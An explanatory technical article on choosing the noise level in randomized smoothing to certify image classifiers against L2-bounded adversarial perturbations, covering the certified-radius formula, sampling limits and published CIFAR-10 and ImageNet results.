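# Choosing the noise level in randomized smoothing for a given L2 attack radius

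## What does randomized smoothing guarantee, and what does the noise level control?

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one whose answers provably stay the same when someone alters the input slightly. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common class. If the majority is large enough, a short formula gives a distance within which no alteration can change the returned class. The main setting is the noise level σ (sigma), the standard deviation of the noise. More noise can protect against larger alterations but makes the copies harder to classify, so the choice of σ depends on the size of attack expected.

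Randomized smoothing responds to a weakness of neural networks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a change too small for a person to see could switch a deep network's prediction more or less at will, and called such altered inputs adversarial examples. The problem persists, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies pairs of images that look identical to a person but get different labels.

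Most defences have not lasted. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that one group of researchers defeated 13 published defences and another defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. It names three approaches that have held up. Adversarial training trains the model on attacked inputs. Formal verification checks the network with proof tools, but scales badly. Randomized smoothing can prove robustness even for classifiers trained on very large image collections, but only for some inputs, and it lowers accuracy somewhat.

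A proof needs a precise threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Here the attacker wants to change the predicted label to any other label. The attacker knows the whole system, including the network's weights and σ, but not the random noise it will draw for the next query. The attacker can add any perturbation δ to the input whose L2 norm is at most r, the target radius.

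The L2 norm measures ordinary straight-line distance. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every coordinate. In an image, a coordinate is the brightness of one colour channel at one pixel, usually rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an L2 norm of 1.0 allows an attacker to change one pixel by the full 255 levels, ten pixels by 80, a hundred by 25, or a thousand by 8. A change of the same size spread evenly over the 150,528 coordinates of a 224 × 224 colour image alters each by less than one level.

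Carlini and colleagues call norm-bounded threat models "highly limited" because they do not match real threats well. They also argue that a system that fails against small norm-bounded perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks, which is a decent reason to start with norm-bounded threat models.

### The certificate

Randomized smoothing uses two classifiers. The base classifier f is an ordinary model, usually a neural network, that labels noisy copies of the input x. Each copy adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of x. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to assign to a noisy copy, and the probability of that class is called the vote share, p_A. Because g is defined by exact probabilities, it is a fixed function of x, and randomness enters only when those probabilities are estimated.

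Intuitively, the noise masks the attack. On a 224 × 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.25 has an L2 norm of about 97, while the attack might have a norm of 0.5. Noisy copies of the attacked image therefore have nearly the same distribution as noisy copies of the original, so the vote cannot shift much between them.

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, turned this intuition into the first guarantee of its kind, using a theory built to limit how much one database record can influence a randomized computation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, proved a larger safe distance with Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Cohen and colleagues then found the largest distance that the vote share can support. The smoothed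 prediction cannot change under any perturbation of L2 norm less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function (CDF). It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, 0.977 becomes about 2 and 0.999 becomes about 3.1. R is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 0.9, for example, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. At a vote share of one half the radius is zero, and it grows without limit as the vote share approaches 1.

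The proof is short when there are only two classes. For a fixed perturbation δ, it assumes that only the vote share p_A at x is known about f. It then finds the worst case, which is the base classifier that gives class A the smallest share at x + δ among all those with a share of at least p_A at x. This classifier assigns class A to points that are common among noisy copies of x and rare among noisy copies of x + δ. Both sets of copies follow Gaussian distributions with equal spread, so the ratio between their densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst base classifier is therefore linear, with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, class A on the near side and the other class beyond.

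For class A to hold exactly p_A of the cloud around x, this boundary must stand at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Now slide the cloud towards it by the length of δ. The share of class A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

and it stays above one half until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary. The certified radius is simply the distance from x to the boundary of the worst possible classifier. In the example with σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 0.9, a perturbation of norm 0.5 leaves class A with at least 61% of the vote. A perturbation of norm 0.7 could bring it down to 45%, and the prediction would flip.

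*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) presents the same fact as a limit on how fast the vote can change as the input moves. Φ⁻¹ converts the vote share into standard deviations, and the result can change by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance, whatever the base classifier is, so doubling σ halves the limit.

Cohen and colleagues describe their guarantee as tight, meaning that for any perturbation longer than R, there is some base classifier with the same vote shares at x whose smoothed prediction changes. The vote shares alone therefore cannot guarantee a larger radius. However, the classifier actually in use may still withstand perturbations longer than R. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which the smoothed classifier returns the same class everywhere, so no attack can succeed, yet the formula certifies a radius arbitrarily close to zero.

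*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that the bound depends only on the vote share, the noise level and the size of the perturbation. This makes the formula widely usable, but it also means the formula ignores everything else about the model and the input. Further assumptions can allow more to be certified. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) derives a new radius by taking into account how fast the base classifier's outputs can change. An input that fails to certify at r therefore lacks a proof of robustness at that radius, but an attacker may still be unable to change its classification.

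With more than two classes, the formula above treats all the classes other than A as one. A tighter formula uses the vote share of the runner-up, p_B, and gives R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). The difference matters when the votes are spread over several classes. If class A gets 45% and the runner-up 20%, the first formula certifies no radius, while the tighter one certifies a radius of 0.36σ. Delattre and colleagues note that the gain is greatest at high noise levels, where the votes are more often spread out. The drawback is that the system must bound several vote shares at once and divide its allowance for error among them. Cohen and colleagues found that the votes outside the top class mostly go to a single runner-up, in which case combining the other classes loses little, and they used the simpler formula.

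### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so a real system has to estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues give one procedure that returns a label and another that returns a label with a radius.

To predict a label, PREDICT draws n noisy copies of the input (n is the sampling budget), runs each through the base classifier and counts the votes. It then applies a binomial test to the counts for the two leading classes, which calculates how likely a fair coin would be to produce a split at least this lopsided. If the result is at most the failure probability α, PREDICT returns the leading class. Otherwise it abstains. With n = 100 and α = 0.001, PREDICT would return the leading class after a split of 70 votes to 25, since a fair coin would produce a split at least that lopsided less than once in 100,000 tries. It would abstain at 55 to 40, which a fair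 coin would match or exceed more than one time in ten.

CERTIFY returns a label and a radius, in four steps:

1. Draw a small number of noisy copies (Cohen and colleagues used 100) and take the most frequent class as a guess at the top class.
2. Draw a fresh and much larger set, typically 100,000 copies, and count how many of them the base classifier puts in the guessed class.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on the vote share that holds with probability at least 1 − α. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard confidence limit for a proportion.
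4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(lower bound). If not, abstain.

The second step uses fresh samples because a class that won the first round by luck would have an inflated vote count, and reusing those votes in the bound would make the radius too large. Picking the wrong class in the first round does little harm, since the true vote share of a class that is not on top cannot exceed one half, so the procedure will almost always abstain.

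If σ = 0.25, α = 0.001, and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies land in the guessed class, the lower bound is about 0.989 and the certified radius is about 0.57. Using the raw share of 0.99 instead would give 0.58. If 990 of 1,000 copies land in the guessed class, the raw share is the same but the certified radius is only about 0.49. Sampling always reduces the certified radius, which is finite even when every copy lands in the guessed class.

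The failure probability α bounds a different error in each procedure. In PREDICT, it bounds the chance of returning a class other than the one g would return with exact probabilities. In CERTIFY, it bounds the chance of issuing a certificate whose class and radius do not hold for g. Neither bound covers misclassification by g itself. If g classifies a photograph of a husky as a wolf, PREDICT can return "wolf" and CERTIFY can certify that label with a large, valid radius. The certificate also applies to g rather than to any particular run of PREDICT, so an attacker may still be able to make PREDICT abstain.

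Both limits apply to one input at a time. Over a test set of 10,000 images with α = 0.001, up to ten false certificates would be unsurprising, so Cohen and colleagues call their results "approximate" certified accuracy. They also computed a high-probability lower bound on certified accuracy for 500 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and its curve almost matched the approximate one.

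Certification is much slower than prediction. On 2019 hardware, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image and 0.15 seconds to make a prediction with 100 copies. Some of the certification time can be saved when the threat model already fixes r, because the system then only needs to check whether the certified radius reaches r. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) gives procedures that make this check with as few samples as possible and keep the same statistical guarantee.

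### Clean accuracy, certified accuracy, coverage and abstention

Discussions of the noise level use four measurements that are easy to confuse. The example below illustrates them with ten invented, unattacked inputs, at σ = 0.5 and a target radius r = 0.5. At these settings, the lower bound on the vote share must be at least about 0.84 for the certified radius to reach r.

| Input | Smoothed label | Lower bound on vote share | Certified radius | Reaches r = 0.5? |
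|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.99 | 1.16 | yes |
| 2 | correct | 0.97 | 0.94 | yes |
| 3 | correct | 0.95 | 0.82 | yes |
| 4 | correct | 0.92 | 0.70 | yes |
| 5 | correct | 0.87 | 0.56 | yes |
| 6 | correct | 0.80 | 0.42 | no |
| 7 | correct | 0.65 | 0.19 | no |
| 8 | wrong | 0.90 | 0.64 | yes |
| 9 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.26 | no |
| 10 | none (top two classes nearly tied) | 0.48 | none | no |

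Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly. Inputs 1 to 7 qualify, so it is 70%.

Certified accuracy at r is the share of inputs that are classified correctly and have a certified radius of at least r. Only inputs 1 to 5 meet both conditions, so certified accuracy is 50%. Most papers report this measure. It is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of norm below r, including attacks invented later, because the smoothed classifier will still classify these five inputs correctly.

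Certified coverage at r is the share of inputs with a certified radius of at least r, whether the label is right or wrong. Input 8 now counts too, so coverage is 60%. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2020) stresses that the radius formula holds regardless of the predicted label. Input 8 is misclassified, and no small perturbation will change its label, even to the correct one.

A system abstains when it returns no label, and how often it does so depends on its rule. If it abstains only when the votes are too close, it abstains on input 10, a rate of 10%. A stricter system uses a certificate gate, which returns a label only if the certificate computed on the received input reaches r. This system abstains on inputs 6, 7, 9 and 10, a rate of 40%. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed this use of certificates, with a person handling the inputs that fail the check. They also measured the fraction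 of certified predictions that are correct, which is five out of six in the example.

### More noise, fewer votes

At a fixed vote share, the certified radius is proportional to σ. But Li and colleagues observed in 2018 that more noise also leads to more classification errors and a weaker majority, so the best choice of σ "is not obvious".

How quickly the vote share falls depends a good deal on training. A network trained only on clean images may misclassify noisy ones, because the two kinds of image hardly overlap at moderate noise levels. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) finds that certified accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 drops sharply when the base classifier is trained without noise. Cohen and colleagues trained each base classifier at the same σ they used for certification. When they tried a mismatch, certified accuracy fell, and training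 with too little noise seemed to hurt more than training with too much. Trying another noise level therefore usually means training another model.

The amount of noise a classifier can tolerate also depends on image resolution. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, so an image with twice as many pixels along each side can take twice the σ for the same vote share. Cohen and colleagues prove that the certified radius doubles as well. This is a smaller gain than it appears, because the same visible change to the picture also has twice the L2 norm at the higher resolution, which makes a target radius hard to interpret without the image size.

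Increasing the noise can raise or lower the certified radius for a single input. For example, suppose σ = 0.25 gives a vote share of 0.99 and a radius of 0.58. If σ doubles to 0.5 and the vote share falls to 0.95, the radius rises to 0.82. If the vote share falls to 0.85 instead, the radius shrinks to 0.52. The radius stays the same at a vote share of about 0.88.

For a two-class linear classifier, the two effects cancel exactly. As σ increases, the vote share falls at the rate that keeps R equal to the distance from the input to the decision boundary, so every noise level certifies the same radius when the probabilities are exact. This rule doesn't hold for neural networks, where the effect of σ on R depends on how fast the vote share falls on the particular inputs.

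## What is the smallest noise level that can certify the radius?

Sampling puts a lower limit on σ. Even if every vote goes to the same class, we cannot conclude from a finite sample that the true vote share is exactly 1. The certified radius therefore has a maximum, which is a fixed multiple of σ. If the target radius r is above that maximum, no input can be certified at r, however good the base classifier is.

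### The cap on the certified radius

Take the best possible case, in which all n noisy copies land in the guessed class. If the true vote share were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ. The lower bound on the vote share is the value of p at which this probability equals the failure probability α, which is α^(1/n). Cohen and colleagues put this bound into the radius formula and get

R_max = σ · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

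For example, with n = 100 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.933. A class with a true share of 93.3% would win all 100 votes about once in a thousand tries, so winning all 100 does not rule that share out. The table gives the cap for four sampling budgets at α = 0.001, with the smallest usable σ (rounded up) for two target radii.

| Sampling budget n | Best possible lower bound on vote share | Cap on certified radius | Smallest σ for r = 0.5 | Smallest σ for r = 1.0 |
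|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93325 | 1.50σ | 0.334 | 0.667 |
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | 2.46σ | 0.203 | 0.406 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.157 | 0.313 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 0.132 | 0.263 |

The same formula gives the number of copies needed for a given ratio of r to σ:

n ≥ ln α / ln Φ(r/σ)

At α = 0.001, certifying a radius of σ takes at least 40 noisy copies, 2σ takes 301, 3σ takes 5,114, 4σ takes about 218,000 and 5σ takes about 24 million. The numbers grow this fast because the tail of the normal distribution thins out quickly, so each further σ requires a vote share much closer to 1. Cohen and colleagues give roughly 100,000 copies for 4σ, which is the right order of magnitude but falls just short of certifying r = 1.0 with σ = 0.25.

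The choice of α has little effect on the cap. With 100,000 copies, relaxing α from 0.001 to 0.01 raises the cap from 3.81σ to 3.91σ, and tightening it to one in a million lowers the cap only to 3.64σ. The formula that uses the runner-up's vote share does not raise the cap. Even if the runner-up gets no votes, the upper bound on its share from a finite sample is slightly above zero, and the cap is the same or slightly lower.

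### Why the floor is not a recommendation

The smallest σ in the table works only for inputs with unanimous votes. At r = 0.5, n = 100,000 and σ = 0.132, one dissenting vote loses the certificate. The number of dissenting votes allowed rises to 5 at σ = 0.14, about 545 at σ = 0.20 and about 2,130 at σ = 0.25.

Real classifiers need room for some dissenting votes, and a radius of 3σ allows about 100 in 100,000. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, Cohen and colleagues certified only 25% of images correctly at that ratio (σ = 0.25, radius 0.75), although clean accuracy was 77%. The floor therefore rules out values of σ that are too small, but a value above it may still certify few images.

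### The cap in published results

The cap explains an odd feature of published certified accuracy, which declines gradually with the radius and then plunges to zero. These are the rows in which Cohen and colleagues report a zero, all with n = 100,000 and α = 0.001:

| Dataset and σ | Cap | Last reported radius above zero | Next reported radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.12 | 0.46 | 60% at r = 0.25 | 0% at r = 0.5 |
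| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.95 | 25% at r = 0.75 | 0% at r = 1.0 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.95 | 49% at r = 0.5 | 0% at r = 1.0 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.50 | 1.91 | 29% at r = 1.5 | 0% at r = 2.0 |

At σ = 0.25, the procedure had too few votes to certify the CIFAR-10 classifier at any radius beyond 0.95. This limit caused the drop in certified accuracy between r = 0.75 and r = 1.0, rather than the classifier becoming fragile.

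The last row also reveals an error in the same paper's summary table for ImageNet, which lists σ = 0.50 as the best noise level for r = 2.0, with 19% certified accuracy and 57% clean accuracy. This is impossible because the largest radius that σ = 0.50 can certify is 1.91. The full results in the appendix give a certified accuracy at r = 2.0 of 0% for σ = 0.50 and 19% for σ = 1.00, so the summary table should have listed σ = 1.00, with 44% clean accuracy. A reader who relies on the summary would overestimate the clean accuracy by 13 percentage points.

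### What more samples cost

Certifying an image consists almost entirely of running the base classifier n times, so the time it takes grows in proportion to n. Cohen and colleagues report 110 seconds per ImageNet image and 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at 110 seconds each would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. Certification is still slow on newer hardware because networks have grown too. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image on an A100 GPU with a larger network, and 691 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image on a Raspberry Pi 4, even with a small network.

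Adding more noisy copies is a poor way to compensate for a σ that is too small. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 copies takes ten times as much computation and raises the cap on the radius by only 19%. Certifying r = 1.0 at σ = 0.20 would take 24 million copies, or more than seven hours per ImageNet image at the 2019 speed. If σ is raised to 0.27, 100,000 copies are enough to certify the same radius, although the extra noise reduces accuracy.

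How much the extra computation matters also depends on when the system certifies. A developer who certifies a test set once and then serves predictions from 100 copies needs the large n only during testing, while a system that checks for a certificate before it answers needs the large n on every query.

### Fewer samples with the same guarantee

When the threat model fixes r, the system only needs to check whether the vote share exceeds Φ(r/σ), and most inputs are far from that threshold. A fixed sample size n is therefore larger than necessary for easy inputs and too small for hard ones. If 100,000 votes are slightly too few, the system cannot draw more and test again, because the first test has already used up the allowed failure probability.

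Voráček solves both problems with confidence sequences, which update an interval for the vote share as sampling proceeds. With probability at least 1 − α, every interval in the sequence contains the true share. The system can therefore check the interval after any number of samples and stop once it lies entirely above or below the threshold. One version recomputes the interval each time the number of copies doubles and gives the k-th check a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)), so the total never exceeds α however long sampling runs. Another version uses an imaginary gambler who bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if the vote share were exactly at the threshold. At fair odds, the chance that the gambler's stake ever grows by a factor of 1/α is at most α, so such growth is evidence that the true share is not at the threshold.

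On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, the betting version needed an average of 531 copies to decide r = 0.5, 2,169 to decide r = 1.25 and 2,130 to decide r = 2. An earlier adaptive method, which tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000 copies, needed 1,976, 3,593 and 4,623 for the same radii. The difference varies with the network. After retraining, the betting version needed 2,206 copies at r = 0.5 and the older method needed 4,150. Both numbers are far below 100,000, and the guarantee is unchanged, with the same α for each input.

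A test based on a confidence sequence still needs at least ln α / ln Φ(r/σ) unanimous votes to certify r, but n no longer has to be fixed in advance. A system could attempt r = 4σ, stop early on inputs that have no realistic chance of being certified, and draw 218,000 or more copies only for inputs whose votes remain almost unanimous.

Voráček also raises the cap at a fixed n. The standard Clopper–Pearson bound is slightly too cautious because a count of votes can take only n + 1 values. Adding one random number to the calculation makes the failure probability exactly α. With unanimous votes, the bound becomes (α/w)^(1/n), where w is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so it is never below the standard bound and sometimes well above it. The guarantee holds as long as nobody redraws w after an unwelcome result. The gain at the cap is small. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the median cap rises from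 3.81σ to 3.84σ, and only about 2.4% of draws of w would certify an input at 4σ.

The class partitioning method of Delattre and colleagues helps different inputs, those whose votes scatter over many classes. Bounding each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes separately would leave each bound only a thousandth of α. The method instead uses 100 preliminary votes to sort the classes into typically three to five groups: the leader, the runner-up, any other strong rival, and all remaining classes merged. It then draws fresh votes and divides α among the groups. The guarantee still holds, and the method requires no extra runs of the network. It does not raise the cap, which drops slightly with three groups and 10,000 copies, from 3.20σ to about 3.16σ.

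Delattre and colleagues also argue that Voráček is wrong to split α between only two classes when bounding two vote shares, because the votes themselves determine which classes those are. Voráček reasons that the class with the second most votes has at least as many as the true runner-up, so its upper bound also covers the runner-up. This reasoning is sound if a separate set of votes chooses the top class, as in CERTIFY. Splitting α in two is then enough for any number of classes. The dispute doesn't affect the test of a single vote share against Φ(r/σ), which doesn't split α.

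A simpler way to save computation is to accept a smaller n and a smaller radius. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, tried this on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers text prompts about an image. They added noise with σ = 0.5 to the image, and a second language model labelled each answer harmful or harmless. On average, the radius certified with 100 copies was about half the radius with 10,000 and roughly 60% of the radius with 1,000. The caps in the first table have almost the same ratios (0.47 and 0.61), which suggests that the votes were close to unanimous on most prompts that certified. On four A100 GPUs, 100 copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38.

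Seferis and colleagues still use the Clopper–Pearson bound for their certificates, so the guarantee mostly holds, provided the labelling model is wrong less than half the time. Their procedure also picks the majority class and bounds its share from the same votes, which with two classes could at most double the failure probability. Using so few copies may be useless for a fixed target radius, because at σ = 0.5, 100 copies can never certify a radius above 0.75.

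### Replacing the votes with an estimate

Other methods save more by estimating the vote share or the radius from something other than votes on the input itself, but this weakens or removes the guarantee.

Delattre and colleagues derive the larger radius from the smoothness of the base classifier. Their theorem is valid, but it needs an upper limit on how fast the network's outputs can change near the input. They estimate this limit by searching for the steepest change, and a search can miss the steepest point, which would make the radius too large. Multiplying the limits for each layer gives a rigorous limit, but for a 110-layer network trained with σ = 0.5 it is about 10 billion, compared with an estimate of 19. They therefore describe their results as an approximation, not a guarantee.

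*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* runs the network once on the clean input and calculates how its outputs would respond to noise if the network were linear near that input. It then draws 100,000 simulated votes from a simple distribution fitted to that calculation. This cuts the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds, and on the Raspberry Pi from 691 to 1.4 seconds. The paper says this preserves the formal guarantee, but its confidence bound covers only the randomness of the simulated votes. The procedure does not reduce the radius to account for the difference between simulated and real votes.

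The paper's results indicate that this difference can be very large. With a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise and σ = 0.5, ordinary smoothing labelled 8.4% of images correctly, while the simulated votes gave 85.4%. The simulation is centred on the network's output for the clean image, so it largely reproduces the accuracy of the unsmoothed network. On most of these images it must be certifying a label that the real smoothed classifier does not return, so the guarantee does not hold.

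Park and colleagues handle the error more carefully. They train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean input and compare its predictions with real votes on a held-out calibration set. They use this comparison to compute a single safety margin, which they subtract from every predicted vote share before calculating the radius. With the allowed failure rate set at 25% for both methods, the share of images classified correctly with a positive radius was within 0.84 percentage points of the share for ordinary smoothing with 10,000 copies. Including training, the method takes less computation than fixed sampling after 50,000 to 100,000 queries, and less than adaptive sampling on CIFAR-10 after about 200,000.

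CERTIFY limits the chance of a false certificate to α for every input, however the input was chosen. The guarantee of Park and colleagues is an average over inputs drawn from the same source as the calibration set, so errors can concentrate on particular kinds of input, and the guarantee does not hold when an attacker chooses the input. Their method can still estimate certified accuracy on clean test data, but it cannot support a certificate gate under attack. The safety margin also caps the radius. A margin of 0.01 would limit every radius to 2.33σ, however many votes went into the training data. Because the second network and its margin apply to only one σ, comparing several noise levels means repeating the set-up for each.

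## Which noise level certifies the most inputs at that radius?

An input is certified at radius r if its vote share reaches the threshold Φ(r/σ). More noise lowers this threshold, but it also lowers the vote share. Published comparisons count only correctly classified inputs, so the best σ here is the one with the highest certified accuracy at r.

| Noise level | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
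|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 99.87% | 99.997% | 99.9999999% |
| σ = 0.5 | 69.1% | 84.1% | 93.3% | 97.7% | 99.87% |
| σ = 1.0 | 59.9% | 69.1% | 77.3% | 84.1% | 93.3% |

The vote share is estimated from samples, and the lower bound on it has to reach the threshold, so the observed share must be slightly higher than the threshold. With 100,000 noisy copies, α = 0.001 and r = 0.5, the observed shares must be about 97.9%, 84.5% and 69.6%.

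At r = 0.5, raising σ from 0.25 to 0.5 certifies some new inputs but loses others. For example, an image gains a certificate if its vote share falls from 96% to 88%, but loses its certificate if the share falls from 99% to 80%. The better noise level depends on which group is larger, which can't be determined from r alone.

### Two toy cases

For a two-class linear classifier, Cohen and colleagues proved that the exact certified radius equals the input's distance to the decision boundary at every σ. Every noise level therefore certifies the same inputs, those whose distance to the boundary is at least the attack radius r.

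For a linear classifier, sampling makes the certified radius depend slightly on σ. With 100,000 noisy copies, an input exactly 0.5 from the boundary typically gets a radius of 0.481 at σ = 0.15, 0.493 at both σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, and 0.487 at σ = 1.0. For an input at distance d from the boundary, the loss is smallest near σ = 0.64d, where it is about 1.25% of d. Almost any σ well above the sampling floor therefore works for a linear classifier.

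In the second case, the input is a single number with a class boundary on both sides. The base classifier returns class A between −1 and 1 and another class everywhere else. At 0, class A's vote share is 2Φ(1/σ) − 1. The table gives the certified radius at 0, computed from exact probabilities and from samples in which the number of votes for the other class matches its expected value.

| σ | Vote share at the centre | Exact radius | Radius with 100,000 copies | Radius with 1,000 copies |
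|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 99.9999% | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | 99.91% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 98.8% | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 95.4% | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 0.75 | 81.8% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 1.0 | 68.3% | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

With exact probabilities, less noise always gives a larger certified radius here, and the radius approaches 1 as σ shrinks. But the sampling cap also falls as σ shrinks, so the best σ is about 0.30 with 100,000 copies and about 0.4 with 1,000.

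When r is fixed, the certified radius only needs to be at least r. With 100,000 copies, any σ from 0.132 to about 0.96 certifies the centre at r = 0.5. At r = 0.9, only values between about 0.26 and 0.36 do. The choice of σ therefore matters most for inputs only slightly farther than r from the boundary.

Most of the decline at high σ comes from the certificate rather than the smoothed classifier. At σ = 1.0, the prediction at the centre holds out to a distance of 0.93, but the formula certifies only 0.48 because its guarantee must hold even if all the noisy copies not classified as A lie on the same side. The problem gets worse with more dimensions. If the input has ten coordinates and class A requires all of them to lie between −1 and 1, the exact certified radius at σ = 0.5 drops from 0.85 to 0.16, although the nearest boundary is still at distance 1.

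Real classifiers have boundaries in many directions at unknown distances, so finding the best σ for one takes an experiment.

### Each noise level needs a classifier prepared for it

A comparison of noise levels is only fair if the base classifier at each level can handle that much noise. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) smoothed an ImageNet classifier trained without noise and certified 4% of images correctly at r = 0.5, compared with 52% for classifiers trained on noisy images. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 3% and 45%. The smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier had a clean accuracy of 9%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

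Training on noisy images works because it raises, at least approximately, the vote share, which is the fraction of noisy copies that get the correct label. Standard training methods cannot optimise this share directly because a count of votes does not change smoothly with the network's weights. Cohen and colleagues replace each vote with the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The logarithm of the average probability is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), and the usual training loss on noisy images is the negative of the latter. Reducing the loss therefore raises a lower bound on the approximate vote share at the σ used in training.

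Some researchers deliberately train and certify with different noise levels. Park and colleagues trained with noise of 0.5 and certified with σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and used 0.25 and 0.10 on two harder datasets. Training with more noise than is used for certification is safer than training with less, since Cohen and colleagues found that too little training noise did more harm than too much. But when one network is certified at several values of σ, the results partly reflect the mismatch between training and certification noise.

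The alternative to retraining the classifier is to denoise the noisy copies before classifying them. Salman and colleagues put a denoising network in front of an unchanged classifier and treated the pair as the base classifier. The guarantee still applies because it holds for any base classifier. When they could use the classifier's weights to train the denoiser, they certified 33% of ImageNet images and 41% of CIFAR-10 images at r = 0.5. They still had to train a separate denoiser for each σ.

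Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, removed that step as well. They used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise of many different strengths. At step t of its noise schedule, such a model expects an image scaled by √α_t plus noise of variance 1 − α_t. Dividing by √α_t shows that the right step for a given σ is the one where

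σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t

so one pretrained model covers every noise level. The denoiser runs only once per noisy copy, and they found that this gave better accuracy than the full step-by-step process. There is one trap in the units. Their diffusion models take pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles all distances, so σ = 0.25 on the usual scale is 0.5 inside the model.

### What the first comparisons found

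Cohen and colleagues trained a separate 110-layer network for each of four noise levels and certified the full CIFAR-10 test set with 100,000 copies per image. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, with the best result at each radius in bold.

| Radius r | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60 | **61** | 55 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 42 | **43** | 34 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 25 | **32** | 28 |
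| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | **22** | **22** |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0 | 14 | **17** |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 8 | **14** |

As expected, the best noise level rises with the radius. Setting it too high and setting it too low have unequal effects. At r = 0.5, doubling σ from 0.5 to 1.0 lowers the share of inputs certified by nine percentage points, while halving it to 0.25 lowers the share by only one. Halving σ again to about 0.12 leaves no inputs certified at that radius because of the sampling cap.

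The one-point lead of σ = 0.5 at r = 0.5 is too small to rely on. A year later, the best noise-trained CIFAR-10 classifier reported by Salman and colleagues certified 45% of inputs at that radius and had 77% clean accuracy. That matches the clean accuracy of the σ = 0.25 model in the original experiment, while the σ = 0.5 model had 66%.

### Better training can lower the best noise level

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, compared seven training methods on CIFAR-10 at three noise levels, again with 100,000 copies. The table shows two of the methods. Gaussian training, the plain method, adds random noise to the training images (here four noisy copies of each). CAT-RS (2023) applies different training losses to easy and hard images. Bold marks the best noise level for each method at each radius.

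| Radius r | Gaussian, σ = 0.25 | Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | Gaussian, σ = 1.0 | CAT-RS, σ = 0.25 | CAT-RS, σ = 0.5 | CAT-RS, σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | **66.7** | 57.6 | 44.1 | **68.1** | 56.8 | 40.2 |
| 0.5 | **50.0** | 45.7 | 36.5 | **58.8** | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| 0.75 | 32.4 | **34.0** | 29.4 | **48.2** | 44.6 | 34.3 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 23.7 | **23.8** | 0 | **38.5** | 31.0 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 15.9 | **18.2** | 0 | **32.7** | 28.1 |
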